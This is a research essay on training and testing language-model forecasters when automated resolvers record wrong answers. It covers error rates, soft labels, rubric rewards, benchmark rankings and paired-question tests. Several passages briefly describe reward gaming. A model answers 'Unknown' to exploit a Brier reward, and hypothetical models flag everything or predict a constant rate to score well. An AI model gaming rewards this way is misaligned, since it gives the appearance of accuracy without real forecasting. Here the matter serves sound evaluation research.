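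To settle the training questions for Foresight-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash read news from after the forecast date and decided whether each event had occurred. The researchers discarded questions it couldn't settle with high confidence. On 293 Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Metaculus had settled those questions itself, so the model can't have improved only by learning how Gemini tends to settle questions. Lightning Rod Labs (2026) reported in July that a successor, Foresight-v3, ranked fourth on ForecastBench.

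OpenForecaster's questions came from news articles. One AI model wrote each question, its criteria and its answer, and another checked them. A third model, given the articles, answered 95% of the questions correctly. The other 5% presumably include both bad questions and the third model's mistakes.

When Chandak and colleagues used only their version of the Brier score as the reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. That answer scores zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores only 0.01 on average, even if the model states the best possible confidence, so guessing added little reward. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced the share of "Unknown" to about 4%.

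AlphaBet takes its answers from Polymarket, so any mistaken ruling there becomes a wrong answer in training. The model forecasts each of 1,028 events on several dates, almost four on average, and receives a reward each time. This gives the model more practice per event, but it also means that each wrong answer is used about four times.

### Random errors

Suppose a resolver gets a random 5% of answers wrong. Among events with a 1% chance of happening, it will record a Yes 5.9% of the time. Of those 5.9 points, 0.95 come from events that happened and 4.95 from mistakes. Random errors therefore pull forecasts towards 50% rather than cancelling out, and a model that fits the record perfectly will never go below 5% or above 95%.

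A developer who knew the error rate could correct the model's forecasts in the same way as they would correct a market price. But the error rate may vary by subject, and then a single correction would be wrong for most questions.

Forecasters have an even stronger reason for caution under the logarithmic score, because the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example where events' true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If 5% of questions are resolved incorrectly, a forecaster who knows every true chance can improve their score by raising any forecast below 9.1% to 9.1% and lowering any above 90.9% to 90.9%. An error rate of 5% is the upper end of the range they cite for one automated resolver.

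Most experiments on training with wrong answers use mathematics rather than forecasting, and their results conflict. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error and measurable harm when 20 to 30% of answers were wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that error rates of up to 30% made little difference in most settings, and that some models tolerated 70% on some subjects.

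*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) suggests why the optimistic results may not carry over to forecasting. A wrong label affects training only if the model sometimes produces that wrong answer. In mathematics, a model may never produce a particular wrong number, so it is never rewarded for doing so. On a yes-or-no question, every attempt puts some probability on the wrong side, and a wrong label gives a higher reward to attempts that put more there.

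### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose a resolver ignores proof published after the deadline, as in the Strategy market, and news always comes out a week late. If an event has a 30% chance of happening within 30 days, spread evenly across those days, it can resolve Yes only if it happens in the first 23, so the model learns to forecast 23%.

That forecast is right for the next question with the same source and resolver, but it is too low for a user who wants to know whether the event will happen within 30 days, and for a trader on a platform that accepts late proof.

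The number could mislead even a user who asks for a date. Mantic's model describes when an event is likely to happen, as a blend of several scenarios, and software then uses that description to calculate the probability that the event happens by the deadline. If the model's training answers had this one-week delay, it would be rewarded for placing events a week too late. Its output would look like a forecast of the event but would include the resolver's delay.

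Whether a model can separate the two depends partly on what its prompts include. Suppose half the training questions come from this strict resolver and half from one that accepts late proof. If the prompts name the platform or include the rule, the model can learn to forecast 23% for the strict resolver and 30% for the other. If they give only the event and the date, it will learn to forecast about 26.5% for both, which is too high for the first and too low for the second.

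When the resolver is wrong more often than right on a recognisable type of question, the model learns to predict the wrong answer. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) proves a similar result for models that grade other models' answers. A model trained on many contracts like the North Korean missile one could wrongly learn that launches rarely happen, because the Pentagon rarely confirms them.

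Late reporting is a problem in OpenForecaster's data. News articles often describe events from weeks earlier, so a question can ask about something that is already over. While preparing their test set, Chandak and colleagues found that about 30% of the dates in the questions were more than a month off. They corrected the test questions but not the training questions, because of the cost. A model trained on such questions may find the answer in the news it receives and so learn to trust recent articles too much.

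Training only on settled questions can also teach a model a false pattern, even if every answer is correct. Imagine 1,000 questions asking whether different events will happen before 2030, each with a 5% chance per year. After one year, about 50 have settled, all as Yes, because none can settle as No before the deadline. A model trained on those 50 would learn that such events always happen, while the true chance over four years is about 19%. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of questions in one benchmark had settled early in this way. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only questions whose original closing date had passed, but they describe doing so only for the test set.

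Questions written from news articles also contain clues to the answer. Paleka and colleagues quote one that asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened. The researchers trained a small language model from 2021 on the wording of such questions, without any news. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing gets 50%, it was right only 55% and 59% of the time.

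An example from OpenForecaster shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has read a question carefully or picked up a hint to the answer. The question asked who would give Harvard one week to hand over records on its exchange visitor program. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, with 95% confidence. Late in training, it correctly answered Marco Rubio with 70% confidence, and pointed out that the background text mentioned the Secretary of State. A careful human would have noticed that too. But an AI model had written the background after reading the answer, and a user asking about the future can't supply such a hint.

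### Remedies that developers have tried

The most common remedy is to drop doubtful questions. Chandak and colleagues' checker rejected 60% of the generated questions, most often because the article didn't clearly settle them. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions produced a better forecaster than training on 30,000 from which they had removed only leaked answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt for this kind of filter, used to have an AI model rate a question's clarity. The prompt contains a warning about words like "endorse".

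If questions are removed when the resolver isn't confident of the answer, the model never trains on unclear wording. Filtering can also change how often the answer is Yes, because confirming that something happened is easier than confirming that it didn't. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions should be Yes, and the resolver is confident about 95% of those but only 80% of the Noes. The remaining questions will be 23% Yes instead of 20%.

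Another option is to replace the Yes or No with a probability, called a soft label. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) used prices from 512 of Polymarket's busiest markets. After training, a model with only 1.5 billion weights matched those prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. When Levy trained models on actual outcomes instead, they ended up answering 50% to every question. However, Levy added a note in October 2026 that those experiments had used the division by spread, which weakens the comparison. Mantic and Lightning Rod have since shown that training on outcomes can work.

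Market prices reduce the effect of luck, but they still reflect a resolver's habits, because traders take those into account. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that prices can also reflect thin trading and herding. Levy's models were also given the full resolution rules, but that didn't guarantee they would apply them. On one question about strikes between Israel and Iran, a news summary contained the false claim that the answer was already Yes. The model forecast 100%, while the market price was 0.6%.

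A newer approach leaves the recorded answer out of the reward. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, used an AI judge to grade a forecaster's searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes. A forecaster that invented a fact or drifted to the wrong time period received the lowest possible reward. On 229 ForecastBench questions, this stage of training improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 with one algorithm and to 0.176 with another.

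Mistaken rulings can't affect this reward, but the judge can still skew it by misreading a question. The grades alone don't explain the better result, because the two algorithms performed differently. On 126 Polymarket questions, the weaker version barely improved, from 0.162 to 0.160.

### Remedies that are still proposals

The remaining ideas appear to be untested as ways of training forecasters. The simplest is to use several resolvers. If three resolvers each make independent random errors on 5% of questions, their majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and a model would learn to forecast 1.7% for an event with a 1% chance, instead of the 5.9% it would learn from one resolver. Using the share of Yes votes as a soft label would also preserve disagreement, so two Yeses and one No would become 67%. But using three resolvers triples the work of settling questions, and it doesn't help if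 all three rely on the same late news report.

Training on paired wordings could teach a model how a clause changes the answer. A developer might ask whether Strategy would sell bitcoin by 31 May, and then whether it would sell and disclose the sale by 31 May. The correct answers are Yes and No, and the questions differ only in the disclosure rule. Someone would have to settle each version separately, and carelessly written pairs would add errors.

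Consistency between paraphrases is not enough to show that a model has learned to use a question's fine print, because a model that ignored all of it could still do very well on paraphrases. After OpenForecaster's training, one measure of inconsistency fell by 33% for paraphrased questions but rose by 46% for questions and their negations.

A model could also give separate probabilities for the event and the recorded answer, with a separate reward for each. Scoring the event probability would require a separate record of what happened. At 15 minutes per case, people would take 250 hours to check 1,000 cases.

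Finally, a developer could reward a model for flagging doubtful clauses, which ordinary outcome training gives it little reason to look for. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a model whose searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25 during training on market outcomes, while its accuracy rose and its calibration error fell by 31%. The model became more efficient, but checking for a late change to the rules helps so rarely that such training could discourage it.

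The reward is hard to design. If the model gets credit for every flag, it will flag everything. If it has to predict formal disputes, which affect about 0.3% of Polymarket markets, it can score almost perfectly by predicting 0.3% every time. A developer could include more disputed questions in training, but the model would then overestimate the risk on ordinary ones unless someone corrected for the higher share of disputes.

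Research on ambiguous requests outside forecasting suggests that too much caution can lower accuracy. In one test in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a strategy of asking for clarification reduced the measure of incorrect assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28, but accuracy also fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. A forecaster could avoid some of that loss by answering anyway and stating how likely the flagged ambiguity is to matter, such as a 10% chance that the disclosure rule will change the answer.

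## How to test whether a forecaster reads a question as intended

An accuracy score doesn't show whether a forecaster has understood a question's rules, because a model can misread a clause and still give an accurate forecast, or read every clause correctly and misjudge what will happen. The score also depends on whether the resolver got the answers right. People who build forecasting tests usually remove the questions with the most disputable wording.

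### A test that AI agents wrote and settled

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, from January 2026, Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch had AI agents write, forecast and settle questions. Agents turned 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, into 14,073 draft questions about events between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Other agents rated each draft for quality, for clarity and for whether an AI system could settle it. Only drafts with top marks on all three passed, and 1,499 questions remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

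The agent that rated clarity had to consider whether a technicality could make the question resolve against its spirit, and whether ten people who saw the question and its source would broadly agree on the answer. Resolvers, however, had to be "extremely literal" and put the written criteria above "reasonable interpretations of the question". These policies are compatible because, if the clarity check works, the literal and intended readings give the same answer. But then the finished test can't be used to tell which reading a forecaster would choose when they differ.

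Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro, one with a different prompt from the other two, judged each question in January 2026. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 decided those. In total, 436 questions resolved Yes, 1,058 resolved No and five were annulled.

An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors in the system's answers. One Yes should have been No, one No should have been Yes, and two questions should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is above 4% because they effectively add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct answer to the sample.

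The expert thought three of the 100 questions needed annulment, which gives an estimated annulment rate of 3.9%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The researchers take this as a sign that their questions are at least as good as human-written ones. The evidence is thin because the interval around the estimate, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus rate. None of the three problems involved the meaning of a word. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one question, and the permitted sources for the other two didn't publish the required figures. A low annulment rate is therefore weak evidence of clear wording. Outside experts who read 149 of the questions rejected 12, or 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

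All five annulments came from Opus 4.5, which was given only the disputed questions, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. According to Bosse and colleagues, Gemini tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new road-safety grants on its website between two dates. Gemini found a "last updated" date within the period on the current page and answered. Depending on its prompt, Opus 4.5 either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right weeks.

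A resolver told to be extremely literal still replaced the required evidence with evidence that was easier to find. The tiebreaker couldn't catch this when all three Gemini agents made the same substitution. Varying the prompt helped a little. The two agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while each of them disagreed with the third agent on 100 or more.

### What wrong answers do to a ranking

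Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score as a forecaster, at 0.134, followed by GPT-5 at 0.149. Wrongly resolved questions can change a model's score by more than that gap of 0.015. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability to an event that doesn't happen. It scores 0.01 if the resolver records No and 0.81 if the resolver wrongly records Yes. If 4.9% of such questions were resolved wrongly, the errors would add 0.049 × 0.80, or about 0.04, to the model's average score.

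This somewhat overstates the problem, because half of the errors the expert found were missed annulments. If only 2% of answers are on the wrong side, they still add 0.016, about as much as the gap between the top two models.

Wrong answers may leave the rankings unchanged because every model is scored against the same ones. Suppose a second model gives 20% where the first gives 10%. The first leads by 0.03 on each question the resolver correctly records as No and trails by 0.17 on each question it wrongly records as Yes. With 4.9% of answers wrong, the first model's average lead falls from 0.03 to 0.02. The lead would disappear only if 15% were wrong. Random errors narrow the gaps between models and favor cautious ones, but they rarely reverse the order unless the models are very close.

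Bosse and colleagues also drew 10,000 random samples from their questions, and Gemini 3 Pro came first in every one, so its lead didn't depend on a few lucky questions. But this check can't detect errors that consistently favour one model, because each sample used the same recorded answers.

### When the resolver is also a contestant

Gemini 3 Pro resolved most of the questions and also ranked first as a forecaster. If it misreads a clause the same way in both roles, it will score well on questions it misread. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it is worth checking in any test where the same model both forecasts and resolves questions.

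Gemini's lead of 0.015 over 1,499 questions adds up to about 22 Brier points. If 2% of the answers are wrong, that is about 30 questions. Reversing the answer to a question changes the difference between two models' Brier scores by twice the difference between their forecasts. For these 30 questions to explain the whole lead, Gemini's forecasts would therefore have to be closer to the wrong answer than GPT-5's by an average of 37 percentage points. That seems unlikely, though a weaker bias could have added to a real lead.

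Gemini also had different evidence in its two roles. As a forecaster, it worked from research that GPT-5 had gathered in October, while the resolvers searched the web in January. Gemini is therefore less likely to have misread a news story the same way in both roles, though it could still have misread the criteria the same way.

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) later removed 82 of the questions because they were ambiguous, might have the wrong answer or had outcomes that people could have known beforehand. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.138 on the remaining 1,417, slightly worse than before, so it must have averaged only about 0.06 on the removed questions. That could be because the resolvers shared its misreadings, but it could also be because many of those questions were easy, since the outcome was already known.

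The same study tested newer models. When every model received the same research, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.141 to 0.153 (lower is better). When the models did their own research, Opus led by 0.131 to 0.143. An answer key biased towards Gemini would have helped it both times, so any such bias wasn't strong enough to decide the ranking. But an older Opus model had broken ties in the answer key, so neither leader was fully independent of it.

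The quickest check would be to have people resolve the questions on which two models' forecasts differ most, since errors on the other questions barely affect the ranking. Bosse and colleagues report 13 minutes per question, so 100 questions would take about 22 hours.

Another option is to have a model that isn't being tested resolve the questions. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) tested how well eight models could write questions whose answers would shift a market's forecast. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resolved the questions, and 96.9% of its answers in a hand-checked sample were correct. But one of the eight models was Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from the same developer and may share some of Sonnet's tendencies.

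### What disappears with the unclear questions

In its spring 2026 contest, Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions, or 9%. It annulled only one of the 100 questions shared with professional forecasters, because of an ambiguity, compared with 29 of the 227 that only bots answered. Metaculus chose the shared questions more or less at random, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The professionals had three days for each question and could comment on it, so perhaps they noticed problems early enough for staff to fix them. Or staff may have taken more care over those questions from the start.

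One misread question can greatly affect the comparison with professionals. For a question that resolves Yes, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of its forecast divided by the professionals' forecast. If the bots forecast 20% and the professionals 80%, the bots would score −139. Adding one such question to the 99 that counted would have more than doubled the gap, moving the bots' average from −1.25 to −2.6, though that is within the margin of error.

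Organisers have good reason to drop a question with no right answer, but they then don't learn which forecasters saw the problem coming. They could also ask forecasters for the probability that the question will be annulled, and score that separately. If 9% of questions are annulled, someone who always says 9% gets a Brier score of about 0.08, which leaves plenty of room for a forecaster who can recognise flawed questions to do better. *CruxBench* kept unresolvable questions in the average with a score of zero, because models could otherwise have gained by writing vague ones. That is fair when the model being scored wrote the question, but it would punish forecasters for somebody else's wording.

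Tests with real money involve similar exclusions. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, gave a Gemini 3 Pro agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days. It finished with $360.67, a return of 80%, or 24% without its three best and three worst trades. They excluded markets on whether someone would mention a certain word, because language models had done much worse on them in earlier data. Traders also dispute such markets unusually often on Polymarket.

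They dropped one more market for its wording, "What will be the top AI model this month?" Its rule specified a model and a time, 10 a.m. on 30 April 2026, but didn't specify a ranking. Several public rankings can differ on any given day. Kalshi's later versions of the contract name the LM Arena leaderboard.

A trader can skip markets, so the profit is still real despite the exclusions, but it was earned by a model that people had steered away from questions it was likely to get wrong. A tournament entrant would have had to answer the question about AI models. An entrant who saw an 80% chance that Kalshi would use LM Arena, a 70% chance that the named model would lead there, and a 40% chance that it would lead if Kalshi used another source should have forecast 64%.

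### Misreadings that people have documented

Some of the best examples of misread questions come from developers describing their own bots. Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026* (2026) collects 37 anonymous survey answers. One developer lost 90 points, almost five times what the winning bot earned on an average question, because the bot didn't know that Metaculus expects forecasters to assume the event hasn't happened yet. Another developer's worst result, almost twice as bad as the next worst, came from a bot that didn't know that questions about something happening "before" a date are about the future.

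Both bots' literal reading was defensible, since something that happened last year did happen before the date. Regular users take for granted that the criteria have not already been met, but the bots did not have this convention. Metaculus tells its own bots in the prompt that "These criteria have not yet been satisfied", but developers who write their own prompts can easily leave this out. A handful of recollections can't show how common the mistake is.

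The developer who lost the 90 points also described a bot that already read resolution criteria quite literally. It combined several nearly independent forecasts, but they all made the same silly assumption, so averaging more runs would not have corrected the error.

Liptay and colleagues published a complete record of an agent working through a tricky clause. The question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a nationwide strike lasting at least seven days and starting between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A two-week strike had begun on 13 October, and the criteria explicitly excluded strikes that started before the window. The agent, running Opus 4.6, first noted the exclusion. A few steps later it concluded that the current strike had started within the window and already met the criteria, but then it noticed the mistake. Its final forecast was 72%, and the question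 resolved No.

The agent's final reading of the question was correct, so its bad score came from taking the union leaders' threats of an indefinite strike too seriously. It forecast 72%, while a stronger system that the researchers had built gave 30%. Someone who saw only the 72% couldn't have known whether the agent had misread the start date or misjudged the lecturers.

Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of that agent's worst forecasts and found significant reasoning errors in 24. The types of error Liptay and colleagues describe mostly concern the motives of politicians and business leaders. The closest to a misreading was the agent's habit of explaining why the most extreme version of an outcome was unlikely and then giving too little weight to a milder version. This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only clear questions because the researchers had already removed the unclear ones.

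### Pairs of questions that differ in one clause

A more direct test would give a forecaster two versions of a question about the same event, with one clause changed. Nobody appears to have published such a test for forecasters. The examples below use the Nigerian strike, as it stood on 21 October 2025, and one of the Kalshi markets that Gu and colleagues describe, as it stood on 22 April 2026. President Trump had signed an executive order on 18 April, one day before that market's window opened, and signed no others that week. The last pair adapts Metaculus's example of a nuclear detonation in Japan.

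| Version A | Version B | How a careful reader's forecasts compare |
|---|---|---|
| The strike starts on or after 13 October | The strike starts on or after 15 October | Nearly 100% for A, much lower for B |
| Trump signs an order between 18 and 24 April | Trump signs an order between 19 and 25 April | Nearly 100% for A, lower for B |
| The strike lasts seven consecutive days | The strike lasts 168 consecutive hours | The same |
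| Trump signs more than zero orders | Trump signs at least one order | The same |
| A nuclear detonation occurs in a Japanese city by 2030 | A new nuclear detonation occurs in a Japanese city by 2030 | The same, and very low |

The first two pairs test whether a forecaster notices a clause that matters, and the next two test whether it overreacts to a clause that doesn't. The last pair tests whether it reads the question as intended. Version B only spells out the obvious intent of version A, so a forecaster that gives 100% for A is reading the words without considering why anyone would ask the question.

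When the two versions have opposite answers, a forecaster who gives the same probability r to both gets an average Brier score of

½[r² + (1 − r)²] = 0.25 + (r − 0.5)².

A forecaster who gives both versions the same probability cannot score below 0.25 on such a pair. In the executive-order market, the trading agent first gave about 77%, in line with the market price, then lowered its forecast to 31% after identifying the date problem. Giving 77% to both versions would score 0.32, while giving 99% to version A and 31% to version B would score 0.05.

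A test of reading should record the Brier score and also whether the forecast moved in the right direction, whatever the outcome. If the Opus agent had given 99% to the earlier start date and 72% to the later one, it would have understood the clause but averaged a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 of someone who ignored the dates and said 50% twice. People would have to decide on the expected direction for each pair beforehand.

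A small difference between forecasts for two versions of a question may be noise. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and its forecasts for the same question had an average standard deviation of eight percentage points. The difference between two single runs on identical text would therefore have a standard deviation of about 11 points. With eight runs of each version, the difference between the averages would have a standard deviation of four points. That is low enough to detect a forecaster that treats "168 hours" as a harder condition than "seven days", if the effect is about ten points.

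### Adding a panel's verdict

Pairs show whether a forecaster responds to the rules, but not whether it is forecasting the event or the ruling. To test that, the testers would ask a panel of perhaps three people to decide, without seeing the recorded answer, whether the event the author cared about had happened. The testers would then score the forecaster's probability for the event against the panel's verdict, and its probability for the ruling against the recorded answer. If the panel splits, they can use the share of Yes votes as a soft label.

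For example, after Strategy disclosed its bitcoin sale, a forecaster who understood the rules well might have raised its probability that the event had happened but kept a lower probability that the question would resolve Yes.

Cases where the panel and the record disagree are rare. If they made up 2% of questions, 200 ordinary pairs would include about four. Testers would therefore have to look for likely edge cases, and the results would show how a forecaster handles hard wording, not how often it fails in general. If three people each spent 13 minutes on each of 200 events, the work would take 130 person-hours.

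Testers also have to avoid giving away the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that questions written from news stories were still suspiciously specific even after researchers added slightly altered versions with the opposite answer. Paired questions can have the same problem, since a window that opens on 18 April suggests that something happened that day. Testers can avoid this by writing the pairs before the event. For past events, they could create many versions and shift the window by a random number of days in each, so that the dates carry no hint.

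FutureSearch's archive would suit a test on past events, because it holds about 10,000 web pages for each question and both versions of a question could use the same evidence. It works only for models whose training data ended before October 2025, which rules out the newest ones. A live contest would be better for those. Metaculus (2026) runs two-week contests of about 60 questions each, in which software writes and resolves all the questions. Metaculus could show each version to a random half of the bots, so that no bot would see both and guess that the test was about the changed clause.
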